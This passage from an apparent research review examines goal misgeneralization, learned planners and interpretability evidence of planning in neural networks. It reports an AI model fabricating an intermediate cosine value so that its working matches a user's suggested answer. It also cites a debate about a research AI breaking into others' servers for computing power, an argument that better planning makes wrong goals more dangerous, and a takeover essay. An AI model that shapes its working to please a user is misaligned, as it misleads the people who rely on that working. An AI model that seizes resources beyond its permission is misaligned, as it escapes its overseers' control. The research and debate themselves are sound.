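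These experiments show that the goals attached to the data can matter a great deal even when the recorded actions and the way the policy acts stay the same. They don't show what the failing policies did. A copying policy with a success rate of zero in the giant maze may have wandered about, or it may have gone efficiently to the end of some familiar short trip.

### The same task in a new maze

A policy trained in one maze may learn where the walls are instead of how to move. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learned to move a kettle while the microwave door was always closed. Opening the door doesn't affect the task, but it could drastically change what the robot does. A policy learning from recordings must learn which features matter, because it has no list of preconditions like the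 one that let regression keep the irrelevant dog out of the cake rules.

Abbasfar and colleagues' method, USB+ATR, learns a set of short skills, such as moving in one direction. It groups states in which the same actions have similar effects, and each skill chooses actions based only on the current state's group. A skill can therefore behave the same way in two corridors in different parts of a maze.

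In one experiment, the skills were trained in a single maze and frozen, and a new controller was trained to choose among them in each new maze. USB+ATR succeeded 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 52 percent for skills from HILP, an earlier method, and 44 percent for skills from OPAL, which copies recorded behavior. With a four-legged robot, OPAL succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in several settings where the recordings showed purposeful trips, but almost never when they showed aimless exploration. A controller trained without skills succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Because the controller received reward in the new maze, these figures measure how useful the skills are for further learning.

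A second experiment involved no further training, but each method received a sample of states from the new maze and a planner that used them to find a route. The averages below cover medium and large mazes and two training datasets of purposeful trips.

| Method | Moving point | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| USB+ATR | 41% | 66% |
| GCIQL | 90% | 6% |
| QRL | 77% | 0% |
| CRL | 0% | 18% |
| HILP | 0% | 10% |
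| HIQL | 4% | 4% |

GCIQL's 90 percent doesn't show that its policy had generalized to the new mazes. Abbasfar and colleagues explain that a moving point's state is just its position, so a planner can find a good route directly from the sampled states. The four-legged robot's state also includes its joint positions, and planning from raw states worked badly. USB+ATR also had an advantage because its planner searched over a learned representation, while most of the others searched over raw states. The table therefore compares combinations of policy and planner, and doesn't show how any of the policies would do alone. Nobody varied the direction of the route search.

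Another of their tests confirms that new goals and new layouts require different things. With the four-legged robot in large mazes, HILP's skills did slightly better than USB+ATR's on new tasks in the training maze (72 percent to 66) but much worse in new mazes (45 percent to 84). In both cases, a controller was trained on top of the skills.

### Obeying the scene instead of the command

Starace's thesis proposed language as a way to prevent goal misgeneralization. When several goals fit the same reward, an instruction such as "go to the key" can state which one the designers mean. The settings Starace used included BabyAI, a simple grid world in which agents follow written instructions. This addresses the question more directly than testing longer routes or new mazes, because the competing goals are explicit and one can see which the agent pursues.

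An instruction may not fully specify an agent's goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as a hidden input that determined which goal the agent pursued.

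A more basic difficulty is that a policy may not use the instruction at all. This has happened repeatedly in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained one such model in the normal way and another on images alone. Over 24 tasks, the normal model succeeded 47.8 percent of the time and the one without instructions 44.6 percent. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image was usually enough to identify the task. A policy that ignores its goal can therefore do almost as well as one that uses it, as in corridors where the charger is always on the right.

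*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested models on its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which places a robot in a familiar scene with an instruction to do a different task that would also make sense there. The models tended to carry out the task that training had associated with the scene, even when the instruction was blank. Removing the object involved in the old task made them much better at the new one. This suggests that they often had the skill to follow the instruction but pursued the familiar goal instead. Of the experiments with explicit goals, this is probably the clearest case of goal misgeneralization, although the models learned from demonstrations rather than from reward.

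*CAST* (2025) changed the training data to address the problem. It compared two otherwise identical models. One trained only on hindsight labels, which describe what the robot did in each recording. The other also trained on counterfactual labels, which describe other things the robot could have done in the same situation. The model with only hindsight labels moved around competently but largely ignored its instructions. When it had to handle objects and more than one task was plausible, it often wavered between tasks, such as putting something in a pot and putting it on a cloth. The model with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often.

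An agent that wavers between two tasks completes neither, which is closer to a capability failure than to pursuing a wrong goal. But both problems seem to have the same cause. A hindsight label gives each recording one description, and if each scene has only one typical task, that description adds no information beyond the image. Counterfactual labels break the link between scene and task, much as moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels broke the link between the coin and its usual position.

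A model that carries out the right task may still use only part of the instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and finds that current models are consistently limited at following the second kind. In their training data, the instruction usually names the task and stays the same throughout the episode while the robot's actions keep changing, so the models may have learned to treat the instruction as a label for the task.

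Agents built on language models usually reach a goal stated in words, but other objects can still attract them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid to a goal. It always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, but it also picked up the key in 17 percent of runs with no door. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected of an agent indifferent to keys. Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need, but they had learned from reward alone, whereas this agent was told its goal. The key influenced its choice of route but didn't replace that goal.

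A planner could also ignore its instructions, as the robots did, if it learned its goal test from scenes that each have one typical task. It could learn to recognize the scene instead of the goal.

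## Experiments on planners with learned models

Besides its test for the goal, a planner may have to learn what must be true before a goal becomes achievable, which subgoals to propose, or what each action does. A mistake in any of these can send the planner to the wrong place even if its final goal is right. Experiments on learned planners therefore need to separate wrong goals from wrong models, but most record only whether the planner succeeded.

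### Learning to plan back from the goal

Classical backward search requires someone to write down every action's preconditions and effects. In *Regression Planning Networks*, Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on demonstrations to predict preconditions. Their system receives an observation, such as an image of a kitchen, and a goal made up of conditions such as "apple in hand".

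One network picks out the conditions that don't yet hold. Another predicts which of them depend on others, and this determines which condition to achieve first. A third estimates whether a low-level controller, such as a program for grasping objects, could achieve that condition right away. If it could, the controller acts. Otherwise, a precondition network predicts from the observation what has to be true first, and its prediction becomes the new goal. If the apple is in a closed fridge, for example, the new goal is "fridge open". The system can work backward for up to ten steps.

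Classical backward search may explore many chains of subgoals before it reaches a subgoal that the starting state satisfies. The precondition network uses the current situation to predict each subgoal, so it can follow a single chain. Its predictions also depend on the demonstrations. In the cake example, the regression rule left out the dog because no action in the plan required it. A network trained only on demonstrations with the dog in the kitchen could learn to treat the dog's presence as a precondition.

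Xu and colleagues tested the system on goals absent from its training. In a grid world with six doors, they trained it to open two doors and tested it on opening four or six. In another grid world, they trained it on two separate tasks, unlocking a door and going through an unlocked door to a marked tile, and tested it on reaching a tile behind a locked door. They compared the full system with three simpler versions. One predicted the next subgoal directly from the observation and the final goal, one only planned backward, and one only ordered the goal's conditions.

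| Version | Two doors (training) | Four doors | Six doors | Tile behind a locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 81% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Backward planning only | 92% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordering only | 99.7% | 46% | 21% | 8% |
| Full system | 99% | 92% | 64% | 99% |

All four versions had learned to unlock doors and to reach tiles behind unlocked doors almost perfectly. Backward planning was enough to combine the two skills, because "on the tile" leads back to "door open", which leads back to "holding the key". Opening more doors also required the system to treat each door as a separate subgoal, so backward planning alone did badly. After training in a simulated kitchen on meals with three ingredients and two dishes, the full system succeeded 97 percent of the time with six ingredients and three dishes, compared with 33 percent for ordering alone and zero for the other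 two versions.

This early result is good evidence that learned preconditions can help a planner reach new goals. It provides little evidence about search direction, because the comparison did not include a planner that searched forward with a learned model. It also doesn't show whether the failing versions pursued wrong goals. A network that unlocked the door and stopped would have been pursuing one of its training goals, but standing at the door without the key would have been a capability failure. The full system's failures with six doors were mostly capability failures, because the precondition network predicted nothing even though no subgoal was within reach.

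A planner can also search backward with a backward dynamics model, which predicts a state and an action that could have led to a given state. Ordinary recordings are enough to train one, since they contain the states before and after each step. But a state often has several possible predecessors. The corridor robot on square 4 may have come from square 3 or square 5, and the model has to represent both. The model may also generate impossible states. Backward search over symbols does too, but it has an exact model that keeps them out of the finished plan, which a planner with a learned model lacks.

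### Subgoals that the agent cannot reach

Many learned planners use a generator, a network that proposes distant states as subgoals, and then choose among its proposals. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied what happens when some of these proposals are infeasible. They built a grid world called SwordShieldMonster, in which an agent earns a reward by finding a sword and a shield and then reaching a monster. The episode ends if the agent steps on lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent cannot drop items, so once it has the sword, it cannot return to any state in which it lacks the sword.

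Some targets are permanently infeasible because they aren't possible states of the environment, such as an image of the grid with no agent in it. Others are temporarily infeasible because they are real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. For example, an agent that has already picked up the sword can't reach a target in which it doesn't have the sword. In the main experiment, about 3 percent of the generator's proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5 percent temporarily infeasible.

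These small shares can do a lot of damage because of how planners choose. The value of heading for a target g is

U = r + γᴰ V(s_end),

where r is the discounted reward collected on the way, D is the number of steps taken, and V(s_end) is the value of the state where the agent ends up. A planner that assumes it will arrive uses the value of g for V(s_end). An impossible state beside the monster can then look excellent, even though the agent will end up somewhere else. Since the planner picks the targets with the highest estimated values, it may choose infeasible ones much more often than the generator proposes them.

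Hindsight relabeling with later states from the same episode doesn't teach an agent to recognize targets it can't reach, because every relabeled goal is one it went on to reach. Once the agent picks up the sword, every later state includes the sword, so it never trains on a target without the sword while carrying one. Its estimate for that case depends on how the network extrapolates. Including earlier states from the same episode helps, but if the agent picked up the sword first, the episode contains no state with only the shield. Short episodes also leave out distant targets, and visited states can't include a state that doesn't exist.

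### Learning to reject a target

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a feasibility evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. It learns by the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ achieves the target and infinite if the episode ends without achieving it. If the target is reachable, the zero at the target anchors the estimates for the states before it. If the target is infeasible, no state ever supplies the zero. Estimates that all start at 3 would rise to 4, then 5, and so on, so the evaluator can learn that a target is infeasible without anyone labeling it.

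The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, which was 16 in these experiments. A planner can use these probabilities to find the chance of reaching a target within any shorter deadline.

The update can do this only for targets that appear in training. Half of the targets in the evaluator's training data came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. The other episodes supply cases such as the state with only the shield, and the generator supplies states that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues used half the data for targets from the same episode because accurate estimates for nearby, reachable targets matter most.

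The generator benefits from different training data than the evaluator. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mingde Zhao's doctoral thesis, reports that a generator trained only on later states from the same episode proposed fewer temporarily infeasible targets than one trained on states from the whole episode. An evaluator trained only on later states would be worse at recognizing such targets.

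### What the evaluator changed

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to three existing planners. The first, Skipper, treats proposed states as points on a map, estimates the cost of traveling between each pair and chooses a route. It trained on 50 layouts and was tested on 80 new ones with different amounts of lava. Each test started the agent far from the monster with neither item. Over 20 training runs, the evaluator reduced the errors in Skipper's estimates for both kinds of infeasible target. Skipper also chose such targets less often and succeeded more often in the new layouts.

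LEAP is more fragile because it looks for a complete sequence of subgoals, and one infeasible subgoal can ruin the plan. If 8 percent of proposals were infeasible and a planner picked five at random, about 34 percent of its plans would contain at least one infeasible subgoal. LEAP failed so often in the 12-by-12 version of SwordShieldMonster that Zhao's thesis reports results for an 8-by-8 version instead. The evaluator improved LEAP's success in new layouts of the 8-by-8 version, and improved it more in another grid world, where all infeasible targets were permanently infeasible.

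In the 8-by-8 world, the best version of LEAP used an evaluator trained half on targets from the same episode and half on targets from the generator, with none from other episodes. Zhao suggests that this version did best because its evaluator learned more efficiently about reachable subgoals. Some of LEAP's improvement may therefore have come from better estimates for good subgoals, not only from rejecting bad ones.

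Dyna, the third planner, uses a learned model to predict the next state and trains its value estimates on the predicted step. With the evaluator added, Dyna skipped any update whose predicted next state seemed unreachable in one step. Skipping these updates improved its performance on the training layouts. The experiment did not test Dyna on new layouts, so it doesn't show whether the improvement generalizes.

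Search direction could matter for this kind of training. Dyna's forward model starts from a real state and predicts the next one, so predicting an impossible state can distort the value of that real state. A backward model would predict the earlier state, so the impossible state would receive the mistaken value. This would probably do less harm because the agent never visits an impossible state, although a neural network could spread the error to real states that resemble it. The Dyna experiments used only a forward model, so they did not test this.

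### Is a bad subgoal a wrong goal?

Zhao's thesis relates this work to Langosco and colleagues' distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure, though the work did not start from that distinction. According to Zhao, a generator that proposes fewer infeasible targets and an evaluator that rejects them both directly reduce goal misgeneralization. Better feasibility estimates also reduce capability failures, because judging whether a target is feasible requires knowing what the agent can do.

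This account counts a bad subgoal as a wrong goal. In SwordShieldMonster, however, an agent heads for an impossible state because it expects that state to lead to the monster. Its final goal is the intended one, and the evaluator helped without changing it. The agent also can't competently reach an impossible state, so this seems closer to a capability failure.

The evaluator would also miss many cases of goal misgeneralization, because it checks only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether reaching it would serve the intended goal. Suppose a generator that learned from corridors with the charger on the right proposes the right-hand room when the charger is on the left. The robot can reach that room easily, so the evaluator would accept the proposal.

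### World models that predict the usual behavior

A planner that simulates forward can have the right goal and still fail because its world model has learned the habits of the agent in its training data. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a formula for this. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the recorded agent takes that action. Someone who watched the agent without seeing its actions would observe the average

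T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

A learned model T̂ collapses if

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s),

so that it predicts what the recorded agent would have done next, whatever action the planner asks about. If the agent always took the same action in a given state, the collapsed model can make no errors at all on the training data.

For example, suppose every recording shows the corridor robot moving right. A model that always predicts the next square to the right fits these recordings perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that moving left from square 3 leads to square 4. A forward planner using this model would find no plan for getting from square 3 to square 2. A backward planner using the same model would also fail, because it would trace square 2 back to square 1 and find nothing that leads there.

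Nam and colleagues tested for this problem with Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In expert recordings, an agent that is far from the block nearly always moves toward it. The researchers then used world models trained on these recordings to plan in new tasks. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to push the block onto the marked T at an angle that makes a plus sign. The researchers checked that each position, angle and action was within the training range, so that only the combinations were unusual.

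To look for collapse directly, Nam and colleagues held a state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much a model's internal representation changed. It changed less where the expert's behavior had been most predictable. This fits the formula, though they caution that a model can be less sensitive to actions and still predict correctly.

All the models were paired with the same forward planner. In each of 30 rounds, it simulates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal and samples new sequences similar to those. The agent then carries out the resulting 25-step plan before planning again. Five models took images as input, while three took the true positions and angles.

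| World model | Input | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Images | 85% | 27% | 46% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | Images | 85% | 85% | 32% |
| DINO-WM | Images | 74% | 11% | 41% |
| DriftWorld | Images | 43% | 0% | 19% |
| IRASim | Images | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Transformer, action adjusts each layer | True state | 93% | 100% | 71% |
| Transformer, action added to input | True state | 92% | 99% | 67% |
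| Small version of DriftWorld | True state | 89% | 99% | 54% |

Four of the five image models did worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T, although moving around freely should be easier than pushing a block into place. The models given the true state succeeded almost every time despite learning from similarly biased recordings, so the link between states and actions in the training data can't fully explain the failures on Avoid-T. Some of the difficulty seems to come from extracting the right information from unfamiliar images.

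The Sensorimotor World Model also did well on Avoid-T. Its training included inferring the action between two consecutive states, which encourages it to retain the effects of actions. This may have helped on Avoid-T, but its success rate on Stack-T was only 32 percent.

Models given the true state still struggled when the new task required contact with an object. All three did worse on Stack-T than on Push-T, and their prediction errors over five steps were 70 to 476 times as large. On Avoid-T, the errors were only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large as on Push-T. In another test, models trained on inserting a peg into a slot were used to plan pulling one out, and the success rates of those given the true state fell from 71–74 percent to 17–25 percent.

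Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the effects combine. In open space, a step left has much the same effect wherever the block is. When the agent is pushing the block, the effect depends on the point and angle of contact, so a new combination can require knowledge that the agent doesn't get from learning the parts separately.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good plans either. In a simple task with two rooms, LeWorldModel's prediction error over 25 steps was slightly lower on new routes than on its training task, but its planning success was also lower, at 81 percent compared with 89. DriftWorld's error was about 99 percent lower on the new routes, but its success dropped from 90 to 73 percent. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model's learned representation can distort the differences between states that a planner needs for choosing well.

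These planners received their goal explicitly, and the success rates don't show what they did when they failed. If a model had collapsed completely, it would predict the same outcome for every action sequence, and the planner would choose arbitrarily, which is a capability failure. A policy that copied the same recordings might instead competently push the block, which would be goal misgeneralization if the agent was supposed to avoid the block. The same bias in the data could make a planner and a policy fail in different ways. One could test this by recording how often each pushes the block when commanded to go to a corner.

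### A better model with the wrong reward

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a planner with a learned transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next state, and a learned reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which estimates how much reward each state will bring. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. If the reward model were systematically biased, however, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization and make the agent more dangerous, because it would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

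PlaNet, a planner that learns from images, has a transition model and a reward model. It generates many action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each leads, and adds up the rewards that the reward model assigns along the way. It then refines the sequences that seem best. Ngo and colleagues say that if such a reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes count as the agent's goals.

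Suppose the corridor robot plans in this way and its reward model assigns 1 to entering the right-hand room, but the charger is now on the left. With a poor transition model, the robot might misjudge the doors and reach the right-hand room in only 30 of 100 attempts. With a better one, it might get there in 95. The robot earns no true reward in either case, but the better model makes it about three times as successful at pursuing the wrong goal. If the right-hand room held something fragile, the better model could also lead to more damage.

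The experiments above did not test this argument. It assumes that the reward model stays wrong while the transition model improves, which depends on what causes the improvement. Recordings of random movement without any reward could teach the robot what its actions do without changing its reward model. Varied experience that includes trips to chargers on the left, with correct rewards, could improve both models.

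The same concern applies to the feasibility evaluator. Rejecting impossible subgoals helps a planner achieve its final goal, whether or not that goal is the intended one. Searching backward would not correct an unintended goal either.

### Would a planner use less familiar means?

Even if a planner and a policy had learned the same wrong goal, they might pursue it by different means. In the online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two writers debate this using the example of an AI system that can complete a six-month research project. If the system needs more computing power, it might make do with what it was given, or it might break into other people's servers to use their chips.

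The other writer describes a range of systems, from one that repeats a memorized sequence of actions to one that chooses every action by chaining back from the outcome it wants. Matt thinks that a capable research system could still rely heavily on what it has memorized. It might combine familiar research habits in new ways without considering a break-in, because it learned no habits like that. It could even know how to break in without using this knowledge in its plans. Matt gives the example of a system that looks ahead when it plays chess but repeats jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

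The other writer replies that research constantly involves noticing what is missing and finding a way to get it, so a system that had practiced this in thousands of situations would probably apply it to computing power too. The writer also claims that any truly novel six-month project would contain more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the search for chips does. Matt has no immediate answer, and the other writer admits that "different" is not well defined.

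Matt later objects that a system's knowledge can be hard to retrieve in some contexts. A language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name her son when given her name. A general habit of looking for useful knowledge might therefore miss a great deal. The other writer answers that general strategies, such as thinking of a hundred related things, work for many kinds of knowledge.

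They also disagree about how long a learned habit would last. Suppose training gives the system a particular research style. Matt expects this to narrow the strategies the system considers without changing its goal. The other writer thinks that, over months of work, the system would notice it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this. The style would be more likely to survive if the system had learned it as a goal.

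The skeptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives some support to Matt's side. It predicts that future AI systems will be flexible, like a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and will walk six if someone moves the lever farther away. But it argues that flexibility within each task doesn't imply a fixed goal across tasks. An assistant could plan how to get someone to a meeting on Thursday and later plan a research project, taking each goal from the user's request. It might also choose from the kinds of plans that people use. The essay is mainly about whether training produces lasting goals, and it has less on what a system would do once it had one.

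Neither side tests its claims experimentally. In the game and robot experiments described earlier, agents with wrong goals mostly pursued them using skills they had practiced in training. This is consistent with Matt's account, but those environments offered few other ways to achieve the goals.

In the dialogue, chaining back from the outcome stands for thorough planning in general. A forward planner that considered every possible action would also find the break-in. The direction of search could still matter if the planner had time to consider only a few options. A search that works back from "more computing power" considers anything that would supply it, however unusual. A forward search guided by a learned policy, as in AlphaZero, concentrates on actions the policy favors. A backward planner that learned its preconditions from demonstrations, as Regression Planning Networks do, could also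 miss unusual options, because it would mostly propose steps that someone had demonstrated.

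## Evidence from inside neural networks

A network with no built-in search may still have learned to search, forward or backward. To find out, researchers have looked for plans in the activations of such networks, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

### Decoding a plan and changing it

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from them. If g is a list of activations, the probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

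l_k = w_k · g,

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights w_k and leaves the network unchanged.

A probe can be accurate because it computes the answer itself from information that is also in the input, so researchers compare it with a baseline probe trained on the raw input. Even a probe that beats this baseline may decode something the network doesn't use. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to always go right, and its camera shows both rooms. A probe could decode the charger's position perfectly from the robot's activations, although that position has no effect on where the robot goes.

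An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter edits the activations, for example by adding the probe's weights for "charger on the left". If the robot then turns left, the information affects its behavior. If the robot still goes right, either the network doesn't use the information or adding the probe's weights is the wrong way to change it.

The two tests can give very different results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way an agent would move from each square. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 72 out of 100, but interventions with it changed the agent's move as intended only 7 percent of the time. A second probe, which predicted how boxes would move, scored 86, and interventions with it worked 49 percent of the time.

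### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examined an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no explicit world model or search procedure. The agent's network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Earlier work had shown that agents of this type solve more levels if they get extra time before moving.

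Bush and colleagues expected such an agent to plan square by square, so they trained probes for two concepts. The first is whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off that square and, if so, which way. The board doesn't show either one, because both depend on the agent's later moves.

Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer has for one square, but predicted both concepts far better than the baseline probes, which received the board. Adding the activations for the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, although adding the surrounding squares of the board helped the baseline a lot. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square in that square's activations.

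Decoding every square gives a map of arrows showing where the agent will push the boxes. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change during the first few moves of a level. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the first chain followed a direct route that was blocked, and a longer route then replaced it. They chose these examples by hand, but a larger test also suggests that the agent improves its plans step by step. When they held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept running.

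For the interventions, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, toward the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked 90 to 99 percent of the time for the agent's own route and 56 to 81 percent of the time for a box's route. Edits with random vectors of similar size worked 4 to 34 percent of the time.

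These levels were simple, whereas the 49 percent that Taufeeque and colleagues reported for boxes comes from difficult levels, where many of the moves they tried to force would have trapped a box. When they counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any alternative move that didn't obviously trap the box, the figure rose to 83 percent.

They also used the decoded plans to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. This lowers its reward and could look like a capability failure, but the agent was apparently gaining time to plan. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps first removed about 75 percent of the early circles.

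### How the network extends and chooses paths

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent was not really searching. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best, and they found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later studied the network's weights and found more of the mechanism (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025).

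The network's layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number for every square of the grid. The study identified 59 of these as path channels, which store the plan. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right. One set of weights extends these paths forward from the boxes, one square at a time, and another extends them backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If a box has two possible paths, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

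To check that the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing just 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

The study also helps explain the earlier difference between what probes could decode and what the network used. The probes had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Directly editing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent 53 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the corresponding probe under the more generous way of counting.

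The way the network chooses between paths affects what the agent pursues. In training, every step costs 0.1 in reward, so a planner that maximized reward would compare path lengths. The path channels don't record length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because a shorter chain connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Connecting first is in effect a proxy for being shortest, and this proxy comes from the search process itself. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference from the training reward harmless. They analyzed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others, all of which extend paths in both directions. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a network that searched in only one direction would have different preferences.

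### Writing toward a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing toward it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses the rhyme first.

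The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They used it to trace which features contributed to each word, then tested the results by changing those features in the original model. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line.

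Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude end the line with "habit" and choose different words leading up to it. Suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself made Claude end the line with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

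Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The study is good evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Claude does so.

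In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over lines ending in each rhyme, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. In one example, steering changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models.

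To test whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. Even without the first line, all the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers found something similar in answers to questions. For instance, steering a model from "elephant" toward "whale" made it less likely to write "an" and more likely to write "a" before the noun.

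Maar and colleagues call the first stage of this process forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance. In the second stage, which they call backward planning, that representation influences the words in between. This doesn't require backward search. A model that already represents "rabbit" as the coming rhyme could generate the words leading to it one at a time, as a goal-conditioned policy moves toward its goal. The rhyme experiments show that a future word can act as a goal, but they don't show that the model searches back from it through a series of subgoals.

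### Methods or models?

Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion about where models store such plans in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions. This advantage generally grew with model size.

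They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright", then on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed to match the second run when they copied all layers at once.

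| Model | Copying at the last word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could find the rhyme there, but changing that information had almost no effect. At around layer 30, Gemma-3-27B copies the information from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads, which carry information between positions. Patching only what those heads had copied changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent from replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of lines.

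Differences between the models explain most of the apparent disagreement about the line break. Ma and Rui got the same pattern when they repeated the test on the largest model of each family, using steering instead of patching. Maar and colleagues, who also used steering, found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. The two studies therefore agree about Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2. Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to compare because Lindsey and colleagues used a different method and didn't analyze the last word of the first line.

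The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of a plan. But a model that improvised the second line and looked back for a rhyme only at the end would also respond to this steering, because it would act as if the first line had ended differently. Their evidence from "a" and "an" and from refilling the second line's last word is stronger, since looking back at the end couldn't explain why the earlier words already fit. Models that don't use the line break may therefore still write toward a rhyme while repeatedly looking back at the word it has to match.

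Even Gemma-3-27B could plan well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to only the line break or only the last word. It did poorly only when they blocked both. An intervention at one position can therefore miss a plan that the network also stores elsewhere.

### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case that looks more like backward search. They gave Claude a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

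The features showed that Claude had worked backward to 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it would later multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working consistently led to those instead. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it could compute, Claude always reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

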